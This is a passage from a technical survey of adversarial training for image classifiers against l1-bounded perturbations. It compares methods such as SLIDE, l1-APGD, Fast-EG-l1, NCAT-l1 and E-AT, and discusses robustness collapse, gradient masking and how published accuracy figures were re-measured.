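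Step length alone does not explain the pattern. SLIDE's steps were probably shorter in Euclidean length with k = 0.05, but l1-APGD's first step, at about 0.97, is longer than the 0.55 of the run that collapsed, and training with l1-APGD still worked. Unlike SLIDE, l1-APGD can recover from a step that is too long by shortening later steps and keeping the best point.

Attack strength may matter more for the final accuracy than for the collapse. But it may not explain the whole ten-point gap in accuracy between l1-APGD training and SLIDE training with k = 0.05, because Yan and colleagues raised l1 accuracy by 8 points on the PreAct ResNet-18 without changing the attack, by replacing AdamW with Muon. Their SGD run on this architecture reached 53.20%, about 7 points less than Croce and Hein's network, with the same radius, number of steps and number of epochs. An easier test is unlikely to explain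 Croce and Hein's higher score, because it was measured with l1-AutoAttack. The learning rate, which Yan and colleagues started at 1.0 and cut in two stages, may explain some of the difference, and softplus may explain some as well.

Training only on sparse perturbations also leaves out denser ones that work nearly as well, at least against undefended networks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) cap how far an l1 attack may change any single value, without changing its total budget. In all 18 of their main experiments on undefended networks, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or less. The effect of a cap varied more on adversarially trained networks, so these results do not show how a network trained on SLIDE or l1-APGD would respond.

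A controlled comparison would train the same network with the same activation function, learning rate and number of epochs, changing only one part of the attack at a time. Seven training attacks would cover the main possibilities:

| Training attack | What it would test |
|---|---|
| SLIDE, k = 0.01 | Whether the collapse recurs |
| SLIDE, k = 0.01, exact projection | Projection |
| SLIDE, k = 0.01, more steps | Attack strength |
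| SLIDE, k varying around 0.01 between images | Variety in density |
| SLIDE, k = 0.05 | Density of the steps |
| l1-APGD starting at k = 0.01 | Dense start |
| l1-APGD starting at k = 0.05 | Reference |

To isolate the effect of attack strength, one could add steps to SLIDE until it raises the loss of a healthy network as much as l1-APGD does. Each attack would need several runs with different random seeds, because one cannot tell from a single run whether a collapse is certain or merely likely. Seven attacks with three seeds and 30 epochs each come to 630 epochs. Croce and Hein (2022) report about 160 seconds per epoch for adversarial training of a PreAct ResNet-18, so the experiment would take about 28 hours, plus extra time for the longer SLIDE attack.

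### Training on a Frank-Wolfe attack

Two years before l1-APGD, Kang and colleagues had already trained networks on an l1 attack that takes the box into account. At each step, their Frank-Wolfe attack moves the coordinates with the largest gradients all the way to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out, the same rule that Croce and Hein later derived as the steepest step inside the box. The attack always measures these moves from the clean image. If $\hat{x}^{(t)}$ is the resulting image at step t, the attack then averages it with its previous position:

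$$x^{(t)} = \Big(1-\frac1t\Big)\,x^{(t-1)} + \frac1t\,\hat{x}^{(t)}.$$

The final image is the unweighted average of all the $\hat{x}^{(t)}$. The first step completely replaces the random starting point, so the starting point affects only the first gradient.

On a random image at radius 12, each step selects about 25 coordinates. After ten steps, the final perturbation changes about 25 values by large amounts if every step selected the same coordinates, or about 250 values by a tenth as much if every step selected different ones. Like l1-APGD, the attack therefore produces perturbations of varying density without fixing the share of coordinates to update. Its weakness is that a poor early choice keeps its full weight in the average, whereas SLIDE's projection can gradually undo one.

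Kang and colleagues added more variety during training by drawing each attack's radius uniformly between zero and the maximum and aiming each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class. If too little variety causes the collapse, this training should be fairly safe. But their tests cannot confirm that it was, because they measured robustness to l1 changes in pixel values only with the same Frank-Wolfe attack, run for 200 steps instead of ten. They also compared 200 steps with 50 and found only minor differences, but this is weak evidence about whether masking occurred.

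The CIFAR-10 results give some reason for suspicion. The table lists the best accuracy that l1 training achieved under the Frank-Wolfe attack at each radius. The radii have been converted to a 0–1 pixel scale, assuming the originals use the 0–255 scale.

| l1 radius | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 24.5 | 97.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.2% | 90.0% | 83.2% | 73.8% | 47.4% | 35.3% |

The last figure, 35.3% accuracy at an l1 radius of 97.9, is hard to believe. An l1 ball of that radius contains the whole standard l∞ threat model, whose perturbations have an l1 norm of at most about 96. It also lets an attacker change 97 values from 0 to 1, so the network would have to resist both kinds of perturbation. Yan and colleagues' convolutional networks, trained at a much smaller l1 radius, reached only 17% to 21% accuracy under l∞ attacks alone. The Frank-Wolfe attack probably missed many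 adversarial examples at this radius, either because it is weak and aims at an arbitrary wrong class or because the network's gradients were misleading. Kang and colleagues also had trouble training on CIFAR-10 at still larger l1 and l2 radii and left out those runs, suspecting that the small size of the images was the cause.

Their networks for ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, offer better evidence of robustness. Each network's score is its accuracy over six attack radii, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on the test attack. Against l∞ PGD, the networks trained on l1 perturbations scored 50, 54 and 59 as the training radius increased, while an undefended network scored 7.3. PGD builds its perturbations very differently from Frank-Wolfe, so a network that had learnt only to defeat its training attack should have done much worse. A total collapse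 is therefore unlikely on ImageNet-100. However, l∞ attacks make small changes to nearly every pixel, and a network can resist those with almost no robustness to larger, sparser changes. It would take a different l1 attack, such as l1-APGD, to rule out a hidden l1 weakness in these networks. The same test on CIFAR-10 would show whether Frank-Wolfe training avoids the collapse there.

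## Single-step training with denser perturbations

The l1 training methods described so far compute at least ten gradients per image to build the perturbation, plus one to update the weights. A single-step attack cuts the total from at least eleven to two. Measured training time falls by a smaller factor. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues needed 2.58 hours to train with l1-APGD and 0.67 hours with their single-step method, a factor of 3.9. In l∞ training, Pan and Yao found that PGD took 3.7 times as long as FGSM with a random start.

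A single-step attack uses its whole perturbation budget based on one gradient, which is risky because the gradient can change a great deal over the step and no later step can correct the direction. On a random image at radius 12, the steepest step inside the box changes about 25 values by half the pixel range on average, a Euclidean distance of about 2.8.

Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using an l1 version of FGSM with a random start. The network collapsed early in training and, according to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, ended with 89.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Stopping before the collapse gave only 32.5% robust accuracy.

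### The Fast-EG-l1 step

Jiang and colleagues blame such failures on a bias towards sparse perturbations, and their method, Fast-EG-l1, makes the single step denser. EG stands for Euclidean geometry. The attack sets the length of the l2 step described earlier to √ε and projects onto an l1 ball twice as large as the one used for testing:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{2\varepsilon}\Big(\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big).$$

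With a test radius of ε = 12, the step has length √12 ≈ 3.46 and the training radius is 24. Both values depend only on ε, so the method adds nothing to tune. It also needs no extra memory.

The length √ε has a simple geometric meaning, whether or not that motivated the choice. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so $\delta_i^2 \le |\delta_i|$ for every coordinate, and therefore

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|\delta\|_1} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

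The step has the same Euclidean length as the longest perturbation the threat model allows, which moves twelve values from 0 to 1. The step usually changes far more than twelve values, so its l1 norm is much too large and the projection has to shrink it.

For the gradient (5, 3, −2, 1) with ε = 1, again ignoring the box, the rescaled gradient is (0.80, 0.48, −0.32, 0.16), with an l1 norm of 1.76. Projecting it to radius 1 gives (0.60, 0.28, −0.12, 0), which changes three coordinates and raises the loss by about 4.1 in the linear approximation, compared with 5 for the single-coordinate step at the same radius. At the training radius of 2, the rescaled gradient needs no projection, so all four coordinates change and the loss rises by about 6.2.

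### How many coordinates the step changes

An idealised calculation gives a rough idea of the density on CIFAR-10. Suppose that the 3,072 coordinates of the gradient are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, that the attack starts from the clean image and that the box plays no part. Each coordinate of the step then has a standard deviation of σ = √(12/3,072) = 0.0625, and the whole step has an l1 norm of about 153. The projection subtracts some amount λ from the size of every coordinate. Writing t for λ/σ, r for the training radius and m for the number of coordinates that survive, we get

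$$2d\sigma\,\big[\varphi(t) - t\,Q(t)\big] = r, \qquad m = 2d\,Q(t),$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The first equation fixes t by requiring the surviving changes to add up to r.

At r = 24, t is about 1.15 and about 770 coordinates stay changed, a quarter of the image. At r = 12, t is about 1.47 and 435 stay changed. One SLIDE step changes 31 coordinates, and ten steps can change at most about 310.

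Ignoring the box has little effect here. The surviving changes average 0.03 and the largest is about 0.15, so only pixels already close to black or white would leave the valid range. The Gaussian assumption matters more. If the coordinates instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the counts fall to about 540 and 270. In the extreme case where the gradient is concentrated equally in 31 coordinates, the step changes only those 31. Fast-EG-l1 has no rule that forces a dense perturbation, so the density depends on the gradient.

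The denser step is also shorter after projection. Under the Gaussian assumption, its Euclidean length is about 1.1 at radius 24, compared with 2.8 for the steepest step inside the box at radius 12. If Fast-EG-l1 succeeds, we therefore can't tell how much of the benefit comes from density and how much from staying where the linear approximation is more accurate.

### Comparison with other fast methods

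Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with l1-APGD training and six other fast methods, most of them originally designed for l∞. FGSM-RS (random start), GradAlign (aligned gradients) and NuAT (smooth outputs) have already come up. The remaining three work as follows:

- N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a wider range than the radius and does not project the result back.
- ATTA saves the perturbation of each image and continues from it in the next epoch.
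- AdaAT is probably the method of Huang and colleagues, which adapts the step size to each image.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. Training times on CIFAR-100 were nearly the same as on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 55.77% | 2.58 | 42.18% | – | – |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 | 38.03% | 46.74% | 22.11 |
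| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 | 36.46% | 45.82% | 29.18 |
| ATTA | 46.57% | 0.67 | 33.74% | – | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 | 35.79% | 30.28% | 23.53 |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 | 33.19% | – | – |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 0.76 | 33.23% | 36.64% | 22.12 |
| AdaAT | 31.84% | 0.88 | 28.64% | 28.62% | 26.96 |

On both CIFAR datasets, Fast-EG-l1 reached about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of l1-APGD training in about a quarter of the time. It led NuAT by only 1.9, 1.6 and 0.9 points, but NuAT took a third to a half longer to train. Each entry is a single figure with no measure of spread, so the leads could be due to chance, particularly the one on ImageNet-100. It is unknown whether Fast-EG-l1 would close the gap to l1-APGD if it trained for the same 2.58 hours.

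The FGSM-RS score of 36.29% probably comes from an unstable method. Sriramanan and colleagues got 0.0% from the same kind of training when they let it finish and 32.5% when they stopped it early. The 36.29% in the table would make sense if Jiang and colleagues also kept weights from before a collapse.

The rankings of single-step methods in l∞ training carry over only partly to l1. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 l∞ benchmark, GradAlign beat FGSM-RS by 4.9 points under AutoAttack (47.99% against 43.09%), and N-FGSM matched GradAlign. In the l1 comparison, GradAlign gained nothing over FGSM-RS, while N-FGSM gained 8 points. NuAT, the best single-step method in the l∞ benchmark, came within half a point of the best PGD training. Fast-EG-l1 is 5.5 points behind l1-APGD, so on these figures single-step training loses more robustness in l1 than in l∞.

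### Why the training radius is twice the test radius

Jiang and colleagues also trained Fast-EG-l1 at five radii and tested every network at ε = 12. The last two columns below are derived. The fourth is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and the fifth repeats the Gaussian calculation.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive attack | Coordinates changed (idealised) |
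|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 69.70% | 38.15% | 55% | 435 |
| 1.5ε | 78.35% | 48.85% | 62% | 610 |
| 2ε | 76.14% | 50.27% | 66% | 770 |
| 2.5ε | 72.77% | 49.63% | 68% | 925 |
| 3ε | 70.05% | 48.10% | 69% | 1,070 |

A larger radius helps partly because a dense step is a weak attack for its l1 size. For the Gaussian gradient, the dense step at radius 12 raises a linear loss by about 27, in units of the gradient's standard deviation, while the steepest step inside the box raises it by about 36 on a random image. Training on the dense step at ε therefore never exposes the network to perturbations as damaging as those in the test, even before accounting for nonlinearity, which widens the gap. At radius 24, the dense step raises the loss by about 48, more than the steepest step does at radius 12.

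Increasing the training perturbation from 2ε to 3ε lowers robust accuracy. Clean accuracy falls by 6 points, while the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack rises only from 66% to 69%.

The first row doesn't fit that trade-off. Weaker training perturbations normally leave clean accuracy higher, yet the network trained at ε has the lowest clean accuracy of the five, and moving to 1.5ε improves it by almost 9 points, possibly because training at ε was unstable. The early-stopped FGSM network of Sriramanan and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with 71.8% clean and 32.5% robust accuracy, because it had trained too briefly to learn either task well. If Jiang and colleagues also kept weights from early in training at ε, the larger radius may have prevented a collapse as well as strengthening the attack. Measuring accuracy under l1-APGD after every epoch would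 show whether it prevented one.

If so, the Euclidean step alone does not make single-step training safe, because at radius ε it already changes about 435 coordinates under the Gaussian assumption. The larger radius makes the perturbation denser, but also longer and more damaging. Changing the step length would help separate these effects. For example, halving the step at a training radius of 24 would shorten the perturbation and increase the number of changed coordinates from 770 to about 1,340.

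### Two scores for l1-APGD training

Jiang and colleagues measured 55.77% robust accuracy for l1-APGD training, whereas Croce and Hein reported 60.3% for their own network. Both figures are for CIFAR-10 at radius 12 under l1-AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested on 1,000 images, so sampling error of about 3 points could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Training time does not clearly explain the rest. Croce and Hein's published training curves cover 30 epochs. At the roughly 160 seconds per epoch they later reported for the same architecture, 30 epochs take about 1.3 hours, roughly half of Jiang and colleagues' 2.58 hours, although the two groups may have used different hardware. Croce and Hein used softplus activations and a cyclic learning rate, which may have helped. Jiang and colleagues list the 55.77% on a conference poster that doesn't give the network or the number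 of epochs, so it is unclear how many of these choices the two groups shared.

Other groups' scores show how much results depend on the set-up. Yan and colleagues reached 53.20% with SGD and 57.57% with Muon on a PreAct ResNet-18. Sriramanan and colleagues list l1-APGD training at 59.5%, though they took most of their baseline figures from Croce and Hein. The range of about 7 points is wider than the 5.5-point gap between Fast-EG-l1 and l1-APGD. Comparing 50.27% with 60.3% would nearly double the apparent drop from using a single step, so the two methods should be compared within one group's experiments.

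### A gradual increase in radius

Before Fast-EG-l1, Sriramanan and colleagues had already trained successfully on l1 perturbations with a single-step method, NCAT-l1, which the comparison above does not include. Fast-EG-l1 trains at twice the test radius, while NCAT-l1 raises the radius linearly from zero and trains at 12 only for about the last ten epochs. Its training radius averages between 6 and 7 over 100 epochs.

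NCAT-l1 combines this schedule with the NuAT objective. Let X be a batch of images, Y their labels, Δ the perturbations and f the network's raw outputs. The attack takes one step to raise

$$L(\theta, X+\Delta, Y) + \lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(X+\Delta) - f_\theta(X)\big\|_*,$$

and training then lowers the loss on the clean images plus the same penalty. The difference inside the norm is a matrix with one row per image. Its nuclear norm, written with a star, is the sum of its singular values, which is large when the outputs change by a lot and in different directions for different images. λ here is the weight of the penalty, and it rises in step with the radius.

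The ablation shows that NCAT-l1 needs the schedule. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 12.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l1 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| NuAT | 92.8% | 1.2% |
| The same, stopped early | 81.2% | 36.1% |
| NCAT-l1 | 80.6% | 55.5% |

NuAT alone collapsed around epoch 50, and the schedule alone only delayed the collapse of FGSM training. With NuAT and the schedule together, five runs with different random seeds averaged 55.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Without the schedule, Sriramanan and colleagues saw both methods collapse in almost every run, so the contrast doesn't depend on a single seed.

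Those failures also cast doubt on NuAT's 48.35% in the other comparison. Jiang and colleagues may have trained for too few epochs to reach the collapse, stopped early, or used a different l1 step. If NuAT works on a short schedule but fails on a long one, it is hard to rank by a single score.

Sriramanan and colleagues tracked the curvature of the loss on test images throughout training. Curvature rose by several orders of magnitude in the FGSM run as the collapse began, which fits the local nonlinearity explanation. But NuAT and NCAT-l1 had similar curvature until NuAT failed, so low curvature at one point in training does not guarantee that a network will stay robust.

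In the main comparison, NCAT-l1 scored 55.9% and l1-APGD training scored 59.5%. On a larger WideResNet-28-10, trained for 50 epochs, the scores were 56.1% and 61.6%. NCAT-l1's CIFAR-10 score is over 5 points higher than Fast-EG-l1's, but it comes from a 100-epoch run that also averaged the network's weights. The two methods are closer when each is compared with l1-APGD training in its own group's results, where NCAT-l1 is 3.6 points behind and Fast-EG-l1 is 5.5 points behind.

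The ImageNet-100 results don't show whether NCAT-l1 or Fast-EG-l1 is more robust. NCAT-l1 kept 48.3% accuracy at an l1 radius of 255, while Fast-EG-l1 kept 46.74% at a radius of 72. However, the difficulty of a given l1 radius depends on image size, and NCAT-l1 used images of 224 × 224 pixels. A meaningful comparison would require the same image size, network and radius.

NCAT-l1 may also show that single-step l1 training doesn't need dense perturbations. Sriramanan and colleagues derive their attack as the steepest step inside the box, which changes about 25 coordinates at radius 12 and fewer while the radius is still growing. If the training perturbations were this sparse, then a gentle schedule and a smoothness penalty can replace dense perturbations. But the implementation differs from the derivation. It starts from random noise on every pixel value, multiplies the gradient by ten and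 uses Croce and Hein's exact projection, all of which could change many more coordinates. Counting the nonzero coordinates in a few batches of training perturbations would show whether they were sparse.

### Single-step results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on single-step training has focused on other norms. Zhong and colleagues studied l0, and Mehouachi and Jabari tested their adaptive-p step in l∞ training under Pan and Yao's benchmark conditions. Training with this step gave 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a percentage point of NuAT, and used 1.42 times as much compute as plain FGSM training.

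As a control, they repeated the same recipe with an ordinary FGSM step, and one of the three seeds collapsed. The other two reached 49.34%, almost the same as the adaptive step, but with about 3 points less clean accuracy. A single run could therefore have made plain FGSM look stable, which matters when reading the l1 results. Five l1 runs support the claim that NCAT-l1 is stable, but the comparison above gives only one score per dataset for Fast-EG-l1.

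## Training on l1 attacks together with other norms

Before l1-APGD, training on l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations together produced l1 robustness more reliably than training on l1 alone. Both Liu and colleagues and Maini and colleagues got their best l1 accuracy this way. Maini and colleagues' l1-only CIFAR-10 network had 7.9% accuracy under three l1 attacks. Their three jointly trained networks had 39.4%, 53.0% and 54.0% under the same three attacks, even though all four networks were trained on the same l1 attack with the same radius, step size and number of steps.

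### Four rules for combining attacks

Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two simplest rules, AVG and MAX. Both run separate l1, l2 and l∞ attacks on every image. If δ_p is the perturbation that the attack in norm p finds, the two training losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{AVG}} = \sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{MAX}} = \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y).$$

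MAX optimizes directly for the worst case but uses only one of the three perturbations computed for each image, while AVG uses all three.

Maini and colleagues combine the norms inside a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD tries the steepest step in each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball and keeps whichever has the highest loss:

$$\delta_p = \Pi_p\big(\delta + v_p(\delta)\big), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \underset{\delta_p}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y).$$

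The three candidates share one gradient, so the only extra computation is the forward passes that compare their losses. A perturbation can combine steps from different norms, but the last projection puts it inside one of the three balls.

The rule that takes the least compute picks one norm at random for each batch and runs only the attack for that norm. Madaan, Shin and Hwang tested this rule, which they called stochastic adversarial training (SAT), and found that it did not perform very well. Their own method adds learned noise to the images and penalises the network for giving different outputs on the clean, noisy and adversarial versions of an image.

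### Reported and re-measured accuracy

The l1 robustness scores first published for jointly trained networks were too high. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein re-tested these networks, along with others trained on l2 or l∞ alone, using l1-AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| CIFAR-10 network | Originally reported, ε = 12 | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 12 | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% | 60.3% |
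| MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% | 58.2% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% | 60.6% |
| l2 only (three networks) | – | 24.0–31.0% | 42.9–50.7% |
| l∞ only (four networks) | – | 4.9–15.1% | 16.0–30.1% |

The l∞ row leaves out the network known to mask gradients. The lowest score in that row, 4.9%, belongs to a widely used network by Engstrom and colleagues.

The joint networks lost 3 to 7 points, which suggests that the original attacks were somewhat weak. Gradient masking is probably not hiding much more vulnerability, because the gradient-free l1-Square Attack left the three joint networks with 63% to 68% accuracy, far more than the gradient-based attacks did.

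Networks trained only on l2 attacks are much more robust to l1 attacks than those trained only on l∞ attacks, but neither kind of training guarantees much at l1 radius 12. An attacker can put the whole l1 budget on one input value, so the largest l1 ball inside the l2 ball of radius 0.5 has radius 0.5, and the largest inside the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 has radius about 0.03. Any robustness at radius 12 is a by-product of the training, and the amount varies between networks.

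### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, drop l2 from training altogether. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), runs either an l1 or an l∞ attack on each batch. The argument for it is exact for a linear classifier. Let m be the classifier's margin on an image and w its weights. The worst l1 perturbation reduces the margin by ε₁ max|w_i|, and the worst l∞ perturbation reduces it by ε_∞ Σ|w_i|. If the classifier withstands both, neither reduction exceeds m, and therefore

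$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

An l2 perturbation of radius r reduces the margin by at most r‖w‖₂. The classifier therefore withstands every l2 perturbation up to radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$. With the usual CIFAR-10 values of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$, this radius is about 0.61, which is larger than the 0.5 normally used in l2 tests.

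A nonlinear network that is robust in both balls is guaranteed to withstand l2 perturbations only up to a radius of about 0.22, because larger ones can lie outside both balls. To test which figure better predicts actual l2 robustness, Croce and Hein fine-tuned a network with several pairs of radii that all had the same product. The guaranteed radius for an arbitrary network ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 across these pairs, but the measured l2 robustness stayed much the same, as the linear argument predicts. MAX and MSD also almost never selected the l2 option during training.

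E-AT chooses l1 more often when the network is doing badly against l1. If e₁ and e_∞ are running averages of the network's training error under each attack, the probability of an l1 batch is

$$P(l_1) = \frac{e_1}{e_1 + e_\infty}.$$

These errors come from attacks already run during training, so the rule needs no extra computation. For an l∞-trained network with 7.7% accuracy under l1 attacks and 48.1% under l∞ attacks, E-AT would begin by using l1 for about 64% of batches if the network's training errors were similar.

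Croce and Hein trained networks from scratch with each rule. They measured l1 accuracy with the two versions of l1-APGD in l1-AutoAttack. On all three joint networks above, these two attacks had given the same scores as the full l1-AutoAttack. Times are for the ResNet-18. "All norms" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all of the l1, l2 and l∞ attacks.

| Training | l1 attack used | ResNet-18, l1 | ResNet-18, all norms | Seconds per epoch | WideResNet-28-10, l1 |
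|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 only | l1-APGD | 59.5% | 22.1% | 195 | 61.6% |
| SAT | l1-APGD | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 | 55.9% |
| E-AT | l1-APGD | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 | 56.0% |
| AVG | SLIDE | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 | 55.0% |
| MSD | SLIDE | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 | 51.7% |
| MAX | SLIDE | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 | 50.2% |

With a good l1 attack, training on l1 alone gives the best l1 accuracy, and adding other norms lowers it by 5 to 7 points. Joint training did better in earlier work because l1-only training failed there.

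MAX and MSD do best against all the norms together and worst against l1 alone. On CIFAR-10 the l∞ attack is usually the most damaging, so MAX selected it three to four times as often as the l1 attack. At that rate, only about a fifth to a quarter of the training images get an l1 perturbation.

### Short fine-tuning

E-AT can also convert a finished network. Three epochs of it on a ResNet-18 take about eight minutes, compared with three and a half hours for the 80 epochs of training from scratch. The result depends on what the network had learnt before:

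| Starting network | l1 accuracy before | After three epochs of E-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Trained on l∞ | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| Trained on l2 | 27.5% | 49.5% |
| Trained on l1 | 60.3% | 55.3% |

Longer fine-tuning helps. After 15 epochs, the l∞-trained network reached 52.1%, close to the 53.0% from full training.

The largest gains came from a WideResNet-70-16 already trained on l∞ perturbations with extra images. According to Croce and Hein, three epochs of E-AT raised its l1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3%, while its l∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Fine-tuning on l1 alone gave the same network 70.2% on l1 and 33.9% on l∞. Each epoch with the extra images takes nearly three hours on a network this big.

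On ImageNet, with an l1 radius of 255, a single epoch of E-AT raised a ResNet-50's l1 accuracy from 0.0% to 24.0%. The epoch took 13.5 hours, compared with 20 hours for l1 training alone.

### Does joint training prevent the collapse?

In Croce and Hein's comparison, the AVG, MSD and MAX networks trained on ten-step SLIDE with its standard settings. L1-only training with the same attack had collapsed to nearly 0%, but the joint networks ended with l1 accuracies between 48.6% and 55.0%, and repeated runs differed by only about a point.

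Two details of the set-up weaken this evidence. For the ResNet-18, Croce and Hein kept the most robust weights from each run, which could hide a collapse late in training. For the WideResNet, they kept the final weights but trained it with TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. NuAT applies a similar penalty, and such a penalty might delay or prevent a collapse even without training on the other norms.

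The comparison by Maini and colleagues is cleaner because their AVG and l1-only networks shared an architecture, a 50-epoch schedule and a sparse l1 attack. The AVG network still had 46.8% accuracy under l1-AutoAttack. Under the pointwise attack, it had 77.0% accuracy, compared with 8.4% for the l1-only network. AVG attacks every image with l1 at every training step, so seeing fewer l1 examples can't explain why the network avoided the failure.

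One possible reason is that the other norms supply the dense perturbations that a sparse l1 attack leaves out. Suppose an attacker divides an l1 budget of 12 equally among n input values. The perturbation fits inside the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 once n reaches 383, and inside the l2 ball of radius 0.5 once n reaches 576. Training on l∞ therefore covers the dense perturbations in the l1 ball, and by this measure adding l2 covers no more of them. This fits Jiang and colleagues' explanation of the collapse.

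But a wide gap remains between the 20 or 30 coordinates changed by a sparse l1 step and the 383 at which the l∞ ball starts to cover the perturbations. Repeated l1 steps fill some of it, though their changes are rarely equal in size. The l1-AutoAttack results show that the joint networks are substantially robust in this gap too, since otherwise the attacks would have found adversarial examples there. The l∞ examples may therefore do more than add missing densities. They may also stop the loss from bending sharply near the training images, which would make the l1 attack's gradients more reliable. Training on two SLIDE attacks, one with k = 0.01 and one with k = 0.2, would add density without adding another norm and help distinguish these explanations.

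The protection is incomplete. Yan and colleagues' Muon-trained network lost most of its l1 robustness while training on random l1 and l∞ batches, a scheme much like E-AT's. Forgetting may have contributed, since networks can lose l1 robustness quickly when training no longer includes l1 examples. The l1 robustness of Croce and Hein's l1-trained ResNet-18 fell from 60.3% to 25.4% after three epochs of fine-tuning on l∞ alone. However, Yan and colleagues' network was still seeing l1 examples, so this kind of forgetting explains at most part of its loss.

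### Gradient masking on MNIST

On MNIST, joint training gave lower l1 robustness than training on l1 alone. Maini and colleagues list Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies at l1 radius 10 as 78.5% with l1-only training, 62.6% with MAX and 53.9% with AVG.

The l∞ part is the likely cause, because it encourages thresholding filters that hide gradients from an l1 attack. On MNIST, a network can ignore every change of up to 0.3, the usual l∞ radius, and still classify the digit. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so the same thresholding would erase much of the picture.

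Maini and colleagues found signs of gradient masking in their own jointly trained networks. Many first-layer filters in the l∞-trained network had a single nonzero weight, which lets them act as thresholds on individual pixels, and AVG and MAX training tended to produce similar filters. The AVG network's accuracy was 66.5% under l1 PGD but only 45.4% under the pointwise attack. They stress that the number of single-weight filters does not reliably predict masking.

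AVG and MAX needed manual adjustment to reach these results. For AVG, the l1 training radius was raised from 10 to 12. For MAX, the l1 attack was restarted more often, and training stopped after four epochs, before the network became too specialised in l∞. Across the search over training settings, only 10% of MAX runs exceeded 40% accuracy over all norms, while about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50%. Against gradient-based attacks alone, nearly all the networks exceeded 50%.

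Croce and Hein later re-tested the published MNIST networks with the full AutoAttack and found much larger errors than on CIFAR-10:

| MNIST network, l1 radius 10 | Maini and colleagues | Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 39.2% | 22.5% |
| MAX | 52.6% | 25.6% |
| MSD | 65.0% | 51.0% |

Their own SAT and E-AT networks averaged about 61% on the same test, so joint training on MNIST does not have to fail this badly. They trained with 50 steps of l1-APGD but only five steps of the l∞ attack. The stronger l1 attack may have exposed thresholds during training, or the weaker l∞ attack may have made thresholds less useful to learn. Training on l1 alone still did better, at 77.2%.

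### Single-step joint training

Sriramanan and colleagues extended their single-step approach to all three norms. They report that, with a suitable training objective, training on single-step attacks matches or improves on the worst-case accuracy of earlier multi-step methods and takes much less computation.

Worst-case accuracy over several norms is only a rough measure of l1 robustness. It can't exceed accuracy under the l1 attacks in the test, so a good score rules out a total collapse against those attacks. But a smaller drop in l1 accuracy may barely change the score, because l∞ attacks usually reduce accuracy the most on CIFAR-10. The E-AT ResNet-18, for instance, scored 53.0% on l1 and 42.4% over all norms, so its l1 accuracy could fall by several points with little effect on the combined score.

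## Robustness against l1 attacks not used in training

A worst-case score over several norms can mask a drop in l1 robustness, and a score from a single l1 attack can be much more misleading if the network was trained on that attack or a similar one. SLIDE, l1-APGD and the attack of Maini and colleagues are all similar, since each steps along the signs of the largest gradient components and then projects back onto the allowed set. An independent test needs attacks that use other search methods.

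### How the evaluation attacks search

PGD-type attacks fix the radius and look for the highest loss inside it. Four other gradient-based attacks look for the smallest perturbation that makes the network answer wrongly:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta \text{ is misclassified},\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

If the smallest perturbation an attack finds has an l1 norm above 12, the network counts as robust on that image at radius 12. The attacks differ mainly in how they handle the requirement of a wrong answer:

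- EAD turns it into a penalty and minimises $c\,f(x+\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$, where f is large while the answer is still right. Statisticians call this mixture of l1 and squared l2 terms an elastic net. Croce and Hein set β to 0.01 and ran the attack with nine values of c, chosen by binary search.
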